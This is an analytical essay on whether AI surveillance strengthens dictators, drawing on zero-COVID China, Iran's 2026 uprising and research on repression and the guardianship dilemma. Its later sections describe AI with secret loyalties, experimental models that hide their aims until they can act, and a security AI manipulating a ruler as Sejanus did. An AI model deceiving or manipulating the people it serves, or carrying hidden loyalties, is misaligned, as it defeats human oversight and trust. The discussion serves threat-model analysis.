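By his numbers, the system would create as many threats as it found if only one in a thousand of the people wrongly flagged turned against the regime. In the example of a million people, that break-even rate is also about one in a thousand after a single test, but it rises to about one in ten after two independent checks. Greater accuracy therefore protects a ruler from backlash as well as saving police time.

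A single screening would still leave people with a reason to comply, because a harmless person has a 1% chance of being flagged and a plotter has a 99% chance. Repeated screening is more likely to weaken that reason. If the police screened everyone monthly and the errors were random each time, a harmless person would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 70% chance in ten years.

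All of this assumes that mistaken arrests hurt the ruler. If each one scares more people out of protesting than it provokes to protest, C(false positive) could be negative, and the ruler would have little reason to want fewer mistakes. The dispute about prediction therefore depends largely on how people react when the state punishes the innocent.

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that the reaction to government violence depends on how much of it there is. He compared the number of government operations, including arrests and shelling, with the number of rebel attacks the following month in 14 districts of Chechnya from 2000 to 2012. For an average district, his main model estimates fewer than one rebel attack after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and fewer than one after a month with 250. In his theory, civilians join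 whichever side is less dangerous to support, so overwhelming violence can suppress rebellion even when much of it hits the wrong people.

He found a similar rise and fall in 60% to 96% of the 71 countries he examined, depending on the data and the model. Few governments repress enough to get past the peak. The average in Chechnya was 17 operations per district each month, well within the range where more repression brought more attacks. These were armed conflicts, however, and an unarmed crowd may give up sooner than a guerrilla band, or win more sympathy.

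Zhukov's work also suggests that better surveillance might reduce the violence a government needs to reach the turning point. Governments with many secret police agencies reached it at about half the level of violence that others needed, measured in standard deviations above their monthly average. The number of agencies is a crude measure of how much a government knows, but the result fits his argument that violence substitutes for information. A government with good AI might be able to frighten its opponents into submission without mass killing.

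The Soviet record contains both reactions. According to police statistics that Gregory and colleagues cite, Stalin's campaign against better-off peasants helped set off 13,754 mass demonstrations in 1930, with 2.5 million participants. The regime won, but the survivors were bitter, and by 1937 Stalin counted them among his enemies. He then had hundreds of thousands of people shot and kept power until his death. The first campaign created enemies, and the second was brutal enough that they didn't bring him down, roughly as Zhukov's curve would predict.

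Evidence from less violent settings is thinner. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, which surveyed the same Zimbabweans more than once, found that nearby repression made opposition supporters and people with no party more willing to protest, even though they thought protesting had become riskier. Ruling-party supporters did not mobilize in response. But the study measured intentions, and people may not act on them when they face police.

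Evidence from communist Poland now offers only weak support for the claim that surveillance itself provokes protest. Hager and Krakowski first reported that it did, using differences in how many Catholic priests the secret police had recruited to separate cause from effect. In their 2024 correction, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, the estimated effect on protests in that analysis shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant, though surveillance still appeared to reduce sabotage. They note that the corrected analysis had few observations and that they had other evidence of a link with protest.

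A ruler can also make backlash less likely. In *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent*, Pop-Eleches and Way (2023) used a panel survey in Moldova to argue that censorship determines whether repression provokes more dissent. Another method is to charge opponents with ordinary crimes. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu found in a survey experiment that such charges lowered people's opinion of a dissident's morals and made them less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf. An AI that searches tax and business records for signs of dissent could presumably also find crimes to charge people with, including people it flagged by mistake.

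Mistaken repression can give bystanders a reason to stay quiet. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, in the Journal of Politics, describes a formal model by the political scientist Jessica Sun in which arresting a businessman frees his land or contracts for someone else. Ordinary work then pays better relative to opposition, even for people who hate the arrests. In her model, making targeted repression easier can also lead a government to use more indiscriminate repression, because the two reinforce each other. If she is right, AI that makes targeting easier won't necessarily spare the innocent, however accurate it is.

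Moderate repression that visibly hits innocent people seems more likely to create opponents than to silence them, at least where others can learn what happened. Extreme repression can work despite its mistakes. False alarms therefore constrain autocrats who want to rule without mass violence, and these autocrats would gain most from a reliable second check. Even with such a check, preventive arrests could leave a ruler with less warning of the protests that do occur. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) shows in a model that preventing protests makes protest less predictable.

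### The panopticon bluff

Surveillance can deter people whom the police would never have caught. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment, so that inmates would behave even when the guard was looking elsewhere. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats get the same effect by advertising AI as all-seeing, and call this the "panopticon bluff". If the police catch one critic in twenty but people believe they catch half, critics will act as if the danger were ten times as great as it is.

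Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to collapse once people see the system fail. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. This finding may not apply well to a police state, because people can't ignore a system that may get them arrested the way they can ignore a forecasting program that keeps getting things wrong.

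False alarms are probably a less direct threat to the bluff than misses are. When people see known critics go unpunished, they learn that the risk is lower than they thought. Seeing the police take away a harmless neighbor teaches them that the system is unreliable but gives them no reason to feel safer, so false alarms may make people angry without making them less afraid.

Surveillance stopped deterring many people in Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women went on breaking it in public. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

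## What China's zero-COVID controls and their sudden end show

Both sides of the dispute cite China's handling of COVID-19. Under its zero-COVID policy, the government tried for nearly three years to stamp out every outbreak, and most people carried a phone code that determined where they could go. In late November 2022 protests broke out in dozens of cities, and on 7 December the government dropped almost all the controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the reversal as their main example of digital control producing unrest instead of stability. People who expect AI to entrench dictatorships can answer that the police traced many protesters within days and that the Communist Party still rules.

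### How the health code worked

The first health codes appeared in February 2020 on Alipay, a payment app, and on WeChat. They spread to more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users, according to *COVID-19 and Health Code*. Most cities ran their own system, as *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* explains, and city, provincial and national codes often existed side by side. Under national standards, each system collected a person's identity, self-reported symptoms and contacts, places visited, and medical results such as virus tests.

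Software applied a list of rules to these records to assign each person a color. Under one version of Shanghai's rules, a code turned red for people who tested positive, their close contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and people from high-risk areas, and yellow for people who missed a round of mass testing, among others (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors*, 2022). Zhang (2022) reported in a local newspaper that in Fujian province, a red code meant isolation at home or in a government facility, and a yellow code restricted travel.

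Because the Omicron variant spread so fast, officials in Fujian used phone data to give red and yellow codes to anyone who might have crossed paths with a case, and checked later. Fujian Daily (2022) told readers that some codes would be wrong. A resident with a wrong yellow code could report it to the neighborhood office, whose staff investigated. The local epidemic office then stamped the paperwork and sent it to the province. The newspaper also advised people to take detours around sealed-off districts.

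Local governments ran the codes, mostly with help from Alibaba, Tencent or other technology companies, so local officials could change a person's color. They had strong reasons to be strict, since the authorities had disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks by May 2022, according to a count cited in Thornton's *The A4 Movement* (2023). That August, Minquan county in Henan province put all 700,000 of its residents under code-based restrictions, then backed down after an online outcry, according to Sixth Tone's *Mass Red, Yellow Health Codes Confuse Henan County Residents* (2022).

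### The bank depositors

Henan's officials had already used the health code against bank customers, for reasons unrelated to disease. In April 2022 several rural banks in the province froze withdrawals. Hundreds of customers traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and their codes turned red.

The city's investigators found that the health codes of 1,317 depositors had been turned red. Of these depositors, 446 were in Zhengzhou and 871 were elsewhere but had scanned a Zhengzhou venue's code that someone sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. The software apparently checked each scan against a list of the banks' customers, which requires no AI. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) identifies the man who made the decision as Feng Xianbin, a senior official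 on the city's politics and law committee, which oversees the police and courts. The city punished him, three other officials and an executive at a data company. The next month, the news site Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the episode destroyed the code's reputation as a neutral health measure, and it probably did, at least among people who heard about it. But the software flagged exactly the people the officials wanted to stop, so these red codes were not false positives. Once a government has a list of troublemakers, it can confine them with very little effort. Zhengzhou's officials had such a list because banks know who their customers are. Nobody could have listed in advance the people who would be furious about a later fire.

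### From one banner to 39 cities

Peng Lifa hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing in October 2022, days before a Party Congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as leader. The banners demanded food instead of virus tests and votes instead of a leader, and called on Xi to step down. The police quickly removed them, but people copied the slogans onto restroom walls and sent them anonymously to strangers' iPhones on the subway. Beijing's police responded by requiring customers at photocopy shops to register their real names. Peng received a nine-year prison sentence, which CIVICUS Monitor dates to July 2025.

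Protests against the pandemic rules were already becoming more common. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023) recorded 48 in September and October combined and 89 in November. Workers at Foxconn's giant iPhone factory in Zhengzhou climbed fences to escape a lockdown and set off on foot for their hometowns.

On 24 November a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, though the Uyghur Times put the toll at 44. Officials denied that anyone had sealed the doors and blamed the deaths on the victims' weak "self-rescue skills". Students held vigils the next day. At one college in Nanjing a woman stood holding a blank sheet of paper, a man snatched it from her, and a video of the scene spread across the country. By the end of the weekend crowds had gathered in at least 39 cities, and many protesters held blank sheets. In Shanghai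 some people chanted for Xi and the party to step down.

Thornton writes that the movement reached 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses, while Freedom House counted 73 protests. The figures may differ because a few posters or candles on a campus don't always count as a protest. The crowds were a tiny part of the population. Freedom House estimated that at least 23,000 people, or about one in 60,000, took part in the protests on any subject that it recorded from June to early December.

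### How the police found people afterward

Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a protester in Beijing who wore a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the plainclothes officers following him. The police had detected his phone near the protest, and they called him the next day. Twenty minutes after the call, three officers were at his door, though he hadn't told them where he lived. The police told another man, who had taken off his mask, that facial recognition had identified him. The article also describes small roadside devices that imitate cell towers and record every phone that passes.

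The phone records also included bystanders, so the police called or visited people to question them. This was practical because the crowds were small and most of the people they traced got only a warning. In Shanghai, officers also stopped people at random and searched their phones for foreign messaging apps. Some detainees had to sign blank arrest warrants, in effect promising not to protest again.

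*China's 'White Paper' Protests* (Richardson, 2025) reports that more than 100 people are known to have been arrested. The true total is still unknown. Chen Pinlin, who filmed the protests, received more than three years in prison, and Yashar Shohret, who performed an elegy, received three. The share of protesters whom the police identified is also unknown, since those who avoided identification have little reason to say so. Some had borrowed methods from Hong Kong's protesters, such as turning off their phones before leaving home and paying in cash.

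### Why the government gave up zero-COVID

The main explanations for the reversal are the protests, infections that were already out of control, and the cost to local governments. The Party Congress helps explain why it didn't come sooner. Associated Press' *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023) reports that medical experts gave the cabinet a detailed reopening plan in March 2022. An outbreak in Shanghai that month ended the discussion, and officials then waited for the Congress, which closed on 22 October.

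Local governments were seriously short of money by then. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, notes that they took in 7.4 trillion yuan in the first eight months of 2022 and spent 14.4 trillion. Their income from land sales and similar sources had fallen by nearly 27%. Pei estimates that zero-COVID added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to health spending that year, most of it local. These pressures had been building since the spring, so they can explain why leaders wanted to end the policy but not why they ended it in the first week of December.

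The timing of the infections is more informative. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from 'zero-COVID'* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates how fast the virus spread under each set of rules.

| Period in 2022 | Rules in force | Time for infections to double |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October to 11 November | Full zero-COVID | 4.7 days |
| 11 November to 7 December | Twenty measures that loosened it | 4.2 days |
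| After 7 December | Very few | 1.6 days |

The first figure is based on official case counts, which were reliable while testing was compulsory. The second is the least certain because no good data exist for those weeks. The third comes mainly from an online survey of symptoms on 26 December.

Infections were therefore growing exponentially four weeks before the protests and two weeks before any loosening, so neither can have started the rise. At the first rate in the table, infections would have grown about seventyfold between 28 October and 26 November. Even under the full rules, each infected person was passing the virus to roughly 1.6 others, so the government would have had to prevent more than a third of the remaining transmission to stop the growth. Shanghai had managed something like this in the spring with a two-month lockdown. Repeating it across the country would have strained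 budgets much further and made people much angrier.

The protests are still the best explanation for the date. On 22 November the government was publicly promising that zero-COVID would not change. Pei compares two front-page commentaries in People's Daily, both under a pen name reserved for the leadership's views. The one on 27 November pledged to maintain zero-COVID, and the one on 28 November didn't mention it. He infers that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, while the protests were continuing. Pei's inference rests on published documents, but it fits what officials told the Associated Press. Three current and former state employees said many in the government thought the protests had sped up the decision, and one called the protests "the trigger".

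ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* offers another account, in which local governments misread Beijing's signals and reopened so fast that Beijing had to accept it. But its example is a local leader who told staff that zero-COVID was over after the central government had announced the new rules of 7 December. The account may therefore explain why reopening was so chaotic, but it doesn't explain Beijing's decision to reopen.

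The three main explanations are also largely compatible. Rising infections led cities to lock down again in November, and the lockdowns helped bring people into the streets. Pei and Thornton both conclude that the protests affected when zero-COVID ended more than whether it ended, and infection estimates support them. Goldberg and colleagues estimate about a million new infections on 7 December. If infections doubled every 4.2 days, they would have reached 32 million a day by 28 December even without any further loosening. The protests probably brought the end forward by weeks or a few months, and turned a gradual exit into a sudden one.

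### What supports the brittleness view

Surveillance on this scale did not prevent the largest wave of political protest in China since 1989, and the controls helped cause it. Protests in China are usually about local matters, such as one factory's wages or one developer's unfinished apartments. Thornton argues that the government gave factory workers, students and middle-class city dwellers the same complaint at the same time by imposing the same tests, quarantines and lockdowns almost everywhere. Sharing a complaint also made it easier for people to guess what strangers privately thought, which preference falsification normally hides.

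The policy change surprised outsiders too. In the risk consultancy RANE's *What China's Zero-COVID U-Turn Means for Xi's Future* (2023), one of its forecasters admitted that he had expected strict lockdowns to last through at least the first half of 2023.

The case gives weaker support to the claim that fear keeps a ruler ignorant, because warnings reached the top even though fear silenced people. Public health experts stopped talking openly about an exit, and Pei argues that a local official who stocked up on fever medicine would have risked looking disloyal. But the founder of Foxconn wrote to the central leadership, and Zhong Nanshan, one of China's most famous doctors, reportedly told Xi in a letter that zero-COVID could not last. On 28 October the government's chief epidemiologist, Wu Zunyou, wrote in an internal document that Beijing city's excessive controls risked "causing social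 dissatisfaction", though he also called the central government's policy "absolutely correct" there. Xi's government kept the policy anyway, and better surveillance would have added little to what its own experts had already written.

Anastasopoulos and Lian present the sudden exit as threshold whiplash. That describes the weeks after 11 November well. Local officials had spent years learning that they could lose their jobs over an outbreak, and when Beijing told them to relax controls without abandoning zero-COVID, some cities loosened and others locked down again. The term fits the decision of 7 December less well, because the government showed that it could retreat by dropping a failing policy within two weeks of a protest. Pei reads the episode partly as evidence of the party's pragmatism. The Shah of Iran and Nicolae Ceaușescu also made concessions, but unlike China's, theirs did not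 get protesters to go home.

### What supports the entrenchment view

After the retreat, China had one of the deadliest months in its recent history. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97% of the population caught the virus in December. The government reported about 81,000 hospital deaths by the end of January. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which range from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. It rates all four studies as having a high risk of bias, because researchers without access to national death records had to use family surveys, obituaries and internet searches for funeral terms. Official records from one district of Shanghai, which are much better evidence, show 2.7 times the normal number of deaths.

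The government ended zero-COVID with barely any preparation, and perhaps a million people died afterward. No serious challenge to the party followed, and by mid-February 2023 its leaders were calling the exit a miracle in human history. Chan (2023), in *Unwritten Endings*, thinks the word "revolution" overstates even the November 2022 protests, because they were limited in size and people joined them for different reasons.

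It's hard to say how much of this calm was due to surveillance. The protester in the balaclava said the police visit had left him "terrified" and that it would be very difficult to mobilize people again. But the government was granting the protesters' main demand while its police were calling them, so many would have gone home anyway. Then nearly everyone got sick. Thornton cites an activist's view that the protests fizzled because workers, students and Chinese people overseas had no organizations connecting them. The party had been suppressing such organizations for decades before it had facial recognition.

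Protests in general also continued despite the tracing. Freedom House's *Three years after the White Paper Movement, the protests have not disappeared* reports that its monitoring project has collected 13,200 incidents. If surveillance frightened people, it may have mostly kept them from joining protests about national politics.

### How much of it was AI

Zero-COVID depended mostly on human labor. Medical workers swabbed whole cities every few days, and Shanghai received 38,000 health workers from other provinces during its lockdown. The guards in white protective suits at gates and barricades were often unskilled migrant workers. The government dismissed them in December, some without their full wages. Even the health code, the most automated part, applied simple rules and needed neighborhood staff to correct its mistakes.

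The code also predicted exposure to a virus, which is much easier than predicting disloyalty. The government could test people who lied about their symptoms, but it has no comparable test for what someone thinks of Xi Jinping. Zero-COVID therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can find hidden opponents, which is what the two sides mostly argue about. It does show that very good data may not keep a policy from failing. Until 11 November the government had an unusually accurate count of infections, and it still could not stop them with measures it was willing to sustain.

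Facial recognition was the part of the response that depended most on AI, and the police used it to identify people who had already protested. This supports the entrenchment view, but only for a task that Anastasopoulos and Lian already accept AI can do. The protests were not a real test of their claim about predicting who will become an opponent. Any forecasts that police software made that November are not public, so the police may have failed to prevent the protests because the predictions were bad, were ignored or did not exist.

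The party's survival is weak evidence for either side, because dominant-party dictatorships seldom fall in any given year. Mass protests raise the risk, but the regime usually survives them. China's rulers also survived much larger protests in 1989, when they used soldiers and had no digital surveillance. Researchers can't credit the cameras with the outcome in 2022 without knowing what would have happened without them. Comparing Chinese cities might help, since police treated protesters differently from place to place. If people who had marched in November 2022 were less likely to protest again in cities with more cameras, after allowing for how harshly each city punished them, that would be evidence that the technology itself made a difference.

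## Whether AI protects a ruler from insiders

Every dictator needs people to command troops, arrest opponents, collect taxes and bring him news. Xi Jinping, for example, needed police officers to trace China's protesters in November 2022. The people a dictator relies on are also well placed to remove him, because they have weapons, secrets and access to him. In Svolik's count, insiders carried out about two-thirds of dictators' forced exits.

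AI might protect a ruler from insiders in two ways. It could help him watch them, which some governments already try to do. It could also do their jobs so that he no longer needs them, but that would mostly require far more capable AI than any government has now.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to crush a revolution is also strong enough to seize power. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the traditional account, a ruler keeps his army weak until he fears a revolution, then strengthens it and accepts a higher risk of a coup.

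The political scientist Jack Paine revised this account in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022). Soldiers can betray a ruler by staging a coup, but they can also stand aside during an uprising. A competent, professional army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to kill for the old one. A less competent force that owes its position to the ruler would lose it if he fell, so it fights. A ruler who fears an uprising may therefore do better with a loyal force than a competent one, unless the revolutionaries would destroy the professional army too.

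Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mass uprising each year.

| Who guards the ruler | Yearly chance that an uprising removes him | Yearly chance of a coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak but loyal force | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| A strong army that always fights | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| A strong army that stands aside half the time | 5.5% | 4% | 9.5% |

If the strong army always fights, the ruler should choose it, but if the chance of an uprising falls to 5%, he should switch to the weak force, as the traditional account predicts. If the strong army stands aside half the time, the weak and loyal force is safer no matter how likely an uprising is.

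An automated force that fought as well as the strong army and never stood aside would cut the risk from uprisings to 1%. It would be safer for the ruler than the loyal guard as long as the people who control the machines had less than a 5% chance of seizing power each year. Much of the dispute about automated armies is over how large that chance would be.

### Watching the elite

Searching an elite for plotters is statistically much easier than searching a whole population. Suppose 300 people are powerful enough to join a coup and three of them are planning one. A test that is right 99% of the time would catch all three and flag about three innocent people. A flagged insider would have about a 50% chance of being a plotter, compared with a one-in-a-thousand chance for a flagged citizen in the earlier example.

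But insiders are unusually good at hiding, because they know roughly what the system records, some of them run it, and generals have many innocent reasons to meet. The software would also have few examples to learn from, since coups are rare and plotters who succeed take control of the police files. Mistakes about insiders are also more dangerous for the ruler. Monthly screening with random errors would produce about 36 false alarms a year, and each arrest of a loyal general would leave the others wondering whether to act before they were arrested too.

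The best evidence that digital monitoring makes a regime's agents more obedient concerns low-level workers rather than generals. Chinese cities employ grid workers to keep watch on households and settle local disputes. Their superiors have always had trouble telling whether they patrol or just say they do. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, and his team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to track which cities bought tools to monitor the public and which bought tools, such as GPS tracking and body cameras, to monitor the grid workers. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that protests fell significantly in cities that monitored their grid workers.

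This weakens Lian's objection that henchmen will shirk, at least for routine work. Cities that bought the tools may also have tightened control in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect. But a ruler can't learn from tracking whether a man walked his route if a general would obey an order to fire on a crowd.

Among its own officials, China's government uses AI mostly to look for corruption. A system called Zero Trust compared records of officials' work and personal lives. By 2019 it had helped catch 8,721 of them, though it ran in only 30 counties and cities (Chen, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*). Officials resisted it. More recently, investigators in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek to find fraudulent claims for old-age subsidies (Kam 2025, *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*). Investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator after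 AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). In January 2026, the party's top anti-corruption body promised more of this (Yang Zekun 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*).

Detecting fake pensioners and rigged tenders is very different from detecting a coup. Still, where many officials take bribes, software that finds bribes gives a ruler a reason to arrest almost anyone he distrusts. It gives the same power to whoever runs the software, so rival factions may use it against one another. Researchers know little about this. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) point out that work on digital repression has mostly overlooked elites, and they study disinformation rather than surveillance.

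### Xi Jinping's purged generals

China's recent military purges look like a natural test of whether surveillance protects a ruler from his generals. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was second only to Xi on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and outsiders had long seen him as Xi's closest military ally. In September the party expelled both men, accusing them of corruption, disloyalty and forming factions, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

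By late October the commission's only member besides Xi was Zhang Shengmin, a general who also holds a post overseeing military discipline (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). A party meeting that month confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including civilians, according to Loo's *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026).

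Many analysts read the purges as a sign of control. Xi removed some of the country's most powerful soldiers without visible resistance. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of China's military, told The Straits Times that he expects Xi to keep "decisive control" over military affairs (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026).

The purges may also be a sign of distrust. If the charges of disloyalty are true, Xi's monitoring caught a disloyal man only after he had become the country's most senior officer. If they are false, Xi feared an old ally whom monitoring could not clear. The commission's empty seats fit this reading, since a ruler who could identify loyal officers should be able to replace disloyal ones quickly. Char doesn't expect the commission to be full again until the party congress in late 2027. But a congress is the usual time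 for such appointments, and dozens of second-rank officers have already moved into other key posts.

No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the investigations, and Stalin and Mao purged their marshals without it. So the case is weak evidence about what AI surveillance can do, though it suggests that China's existing surveillance hasn't made Xi feel safe. In terms of the guardianship dilemma, Xi seems to have given up some competence for loyalty, and the purges may have weakened his military. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer with combat experience, and Ruby Osman, a China analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, expects turmoil on this scale to cause problems for complex operations such as a full-scale attack on Taiwan.

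### Machines in place of soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let a ruler do without generals he can't be sure of. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and this spreads power through society. AI that surpassed human experts could do their work, with robots for the physical tasks. Engineers could build these systems to obey one person, so the ruler wouldn't have to keep earning soldiers' loyalty.

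The three researchers worry that haste and pressure from the top will lead to AI that obeys a leader in this way, though they don't expect it to do so by default. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a military rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Once such a force exists, the ruler could replace the allies who helped him take power.

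Much of the report concerns coups in democracies, and the safeguards it recommends include audits and independent oversight. A dictator already in office would face fewer people who could stop him, but he would need AI well beyond today's and a great many robots. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Most dictators can hire soldiers for much less than $18 an hour.

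For now, even the most advanced surveillance state depends on people. Minxin Pei wrote in China Leadership Monitor that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on "labor and organization" rather than facial recognition or big data. Local officials and informants still have to check in person where people on the watch lists are.

### Iran in January 2026

The uprising in Iran shows how much a regime can still depend on armed men. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and grew into a movement of millions, despite the AI cameras the government had installed after the previous wave of protests. In the big cities, security forces at first fired shotgun pellets. Middle East Eye reported that they had used live ammunition mostly in smaller cities where protesters had raided government buildings, but that this changed after the authorities shut down the internet.

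Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, told his security council to "show no mercy", according to New York Times reporting cited by The Washington Times (2026). Officials said security forces had orders to shoot to kill, and verified footage showed them opening fire in at least 19 cities (The Jerusalem Post). Amnesty International (2026) found that they fired from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos. Those responsible included the police and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army. Most of the killing happened on 8 and 9 January.

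The number of dead is still disputed, largely because of the internet shutdown. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* gives the minimum in its title. By 30 January the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026) put confirmed deaths at 6,479, with another 17,091 under review, and some reports put the total above 30,000. On any of these figures, many men obeyed an order to shoot unarmed people. They did so at some risk, since state media reported at least 121 deaths among the security forces and judiciary.

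The cameras did not keep people at home, and the regime survived because its forces fired on protesters. This supports the brittleness view of surveillance, but it also shows that surveillance may not matter most. A regime that fails to see an uprising coming can still survive it if its forces are willing to kill enough people.

Automation would have changed little in Iran that January, because the ruler already had enough people willing to shoot. Paine's argument helps explain their willingness. The Guards exist to protect the Islamic Republic and have extensive interests in energy, construction and infrastructure (Stephen 2026, *'They are calling the shots'*), so they would lose a great deal if it fell. An automated force would matter more to a ruler like Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose army stopped firing. If machines gave every dictator a force as obedient as Iran's, most uprisings that now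 succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot would fail.

### Iran after the shooting

The Guards gained power in return for their loyalty. On 28 February an American-Israeli strike killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba, who was injured in the strike, succeeded him eight days later. *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) reports that nobody has seen the new leader in public since. He sends written messages or speaks through deputies. In August, according to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman 2026), he gave top military posts to hardliners and put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the national security council.

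Observers disagree about who is running Iran. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said on 5 December that the Guards were in charge and suggested they could remove Mojtaba if they chose, though he gave no evidence. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reports that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominate decisions. Azizi thinks Mojtaba is consolidating his own power and that Rezaei's rise reflects this. Stephen points out that the recent appointments fit either account. An influential body of clerics has just strengthened Mojtaba's religious standing by recognizing him as one of the highest authorities in Shiite Islam.

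If Ratcliffe is right, the men who saved the regime in January had taken it over by December, which is the danger in the guardianship dilemma. By Geddes and colleagues' definition, the takeover might count as the end of the regime, since generals rather than clerics would now choose the leader. Iran's regime would then have fallen to its own guards even though the state had crushed the uprising.

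With an automated force, Ali Khamenei would have owed the Revolutionary Guards less. But robots that fire on crowds would not have protected him from an air strike. Someone would have had to take charge of the robots in the eight days after his death, and that person could probably have chosen the next leader.

### The new palace guard

Machines also need people to update them, repair them and decide whose orders they accept. A ruler might depend on a hundred engineers instead of half a million soldiers. The engineers would be easier to watch and to pay well, but each would be far more dangerous than a soldier. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene, so a disloyal engineer might need to control only a fraction of the machines.

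Automation also makes betrayal more of an all-or-nothing event. Suppose a ruler has 100 human units, and each has a separate 2% chance of refusing to fire. On average two refuse, and the other 98 put down the uprising. If one piece of software runs all 100 units and there is a 2% chance that it obeys someone else, then there is a 2% chance that he loses his whole army at once. (Human refusals aren't really separate, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but they usually spread over hours or days, which gives a ruler some time to react.)

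Dictators have long divided the armed forces that could overthrow them, as Iran did when it set up the Revolutionary Guards alongside the regular army. A ruler could do the same with AI by buying systems from several suppliers and having each system monitor the others. Forethought recommends almost the same thing to democracies, so that no leader can command enough military AI to stage a coup. But each additional supplier or team of engineers is another group a dictator depends on.

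A strong reply from those who think AI entrenches dictators is that a ruler could dismiss the engineers too if AI became good enough to maintain and improve other AI. He would then have to trust the AI systems, and even if they were reliably obedient, someone might have secretly built them to obey another person. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies most likely to do this. It notes that researchers have already produced experimental models that hide their real aims until they can act on them, and it expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect. Most dictators don't have an advanced AI industry, so they would have to rely on a foreign supplier's assurance that its systems had no secret loyalties.

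### The adviser who controls the news

A ruler can also lose power while staying in office. In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictator who relies on AI to decide whom to trust may become its puppet. He compares such an AI to Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard. Sejanus persuaded Tiberius that he was surrounded by plots, and after the emperor withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled most of what he heard. In a modern version, a security system warns the ruler that his defense minister will kill him in the morning. If the ruler acts on the warning, he lets the system decide who lives, but he risks being killed if he ignores it.

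Harari thinks an AI would find it easier to take control of a dictatorship than of a democracy, since it would need to manipulate only one suspicious person. This reverses his earlier argument that centralized information might help dictatorships, because the more information flows to one place, the more power goes to whoever controls that place.

The argument holds even if AI never has aims of its own, because an official who can edit what the system reads, or choose which of its warnings reach the ruler, would have much the same power as Sejanus. It also applies without AI. Mojtaba Khamenei's reliance on notes and deputies is one reason outsiders can't tell whether he is directing the Guards or they are directing him.

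Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed after, by one ancient account, his sister-in-law sent him a warning through a trusted slave. A modern ruler could protect himself in a similar way by keeping a few human informants and asking several separate AI systems the same question. Asking several systems would help much less if they drew on the same files, and he would still need a way to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

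### Reasons to plot early

Generals and ministers who expect AI to make them unnecessary may attempt a coup before it does. A ruler who needs his generals has to treat them well. He can promise to keep doing so after automation, but by then nobody will be able to enforce the promise. Suppose a general thinks a coup has a 30% chance of success. He should probably wait if he expects to keep his position after automation, but he has a reason to act now if he thinks he has only a 20% chance of keeping it, or of staying alive.

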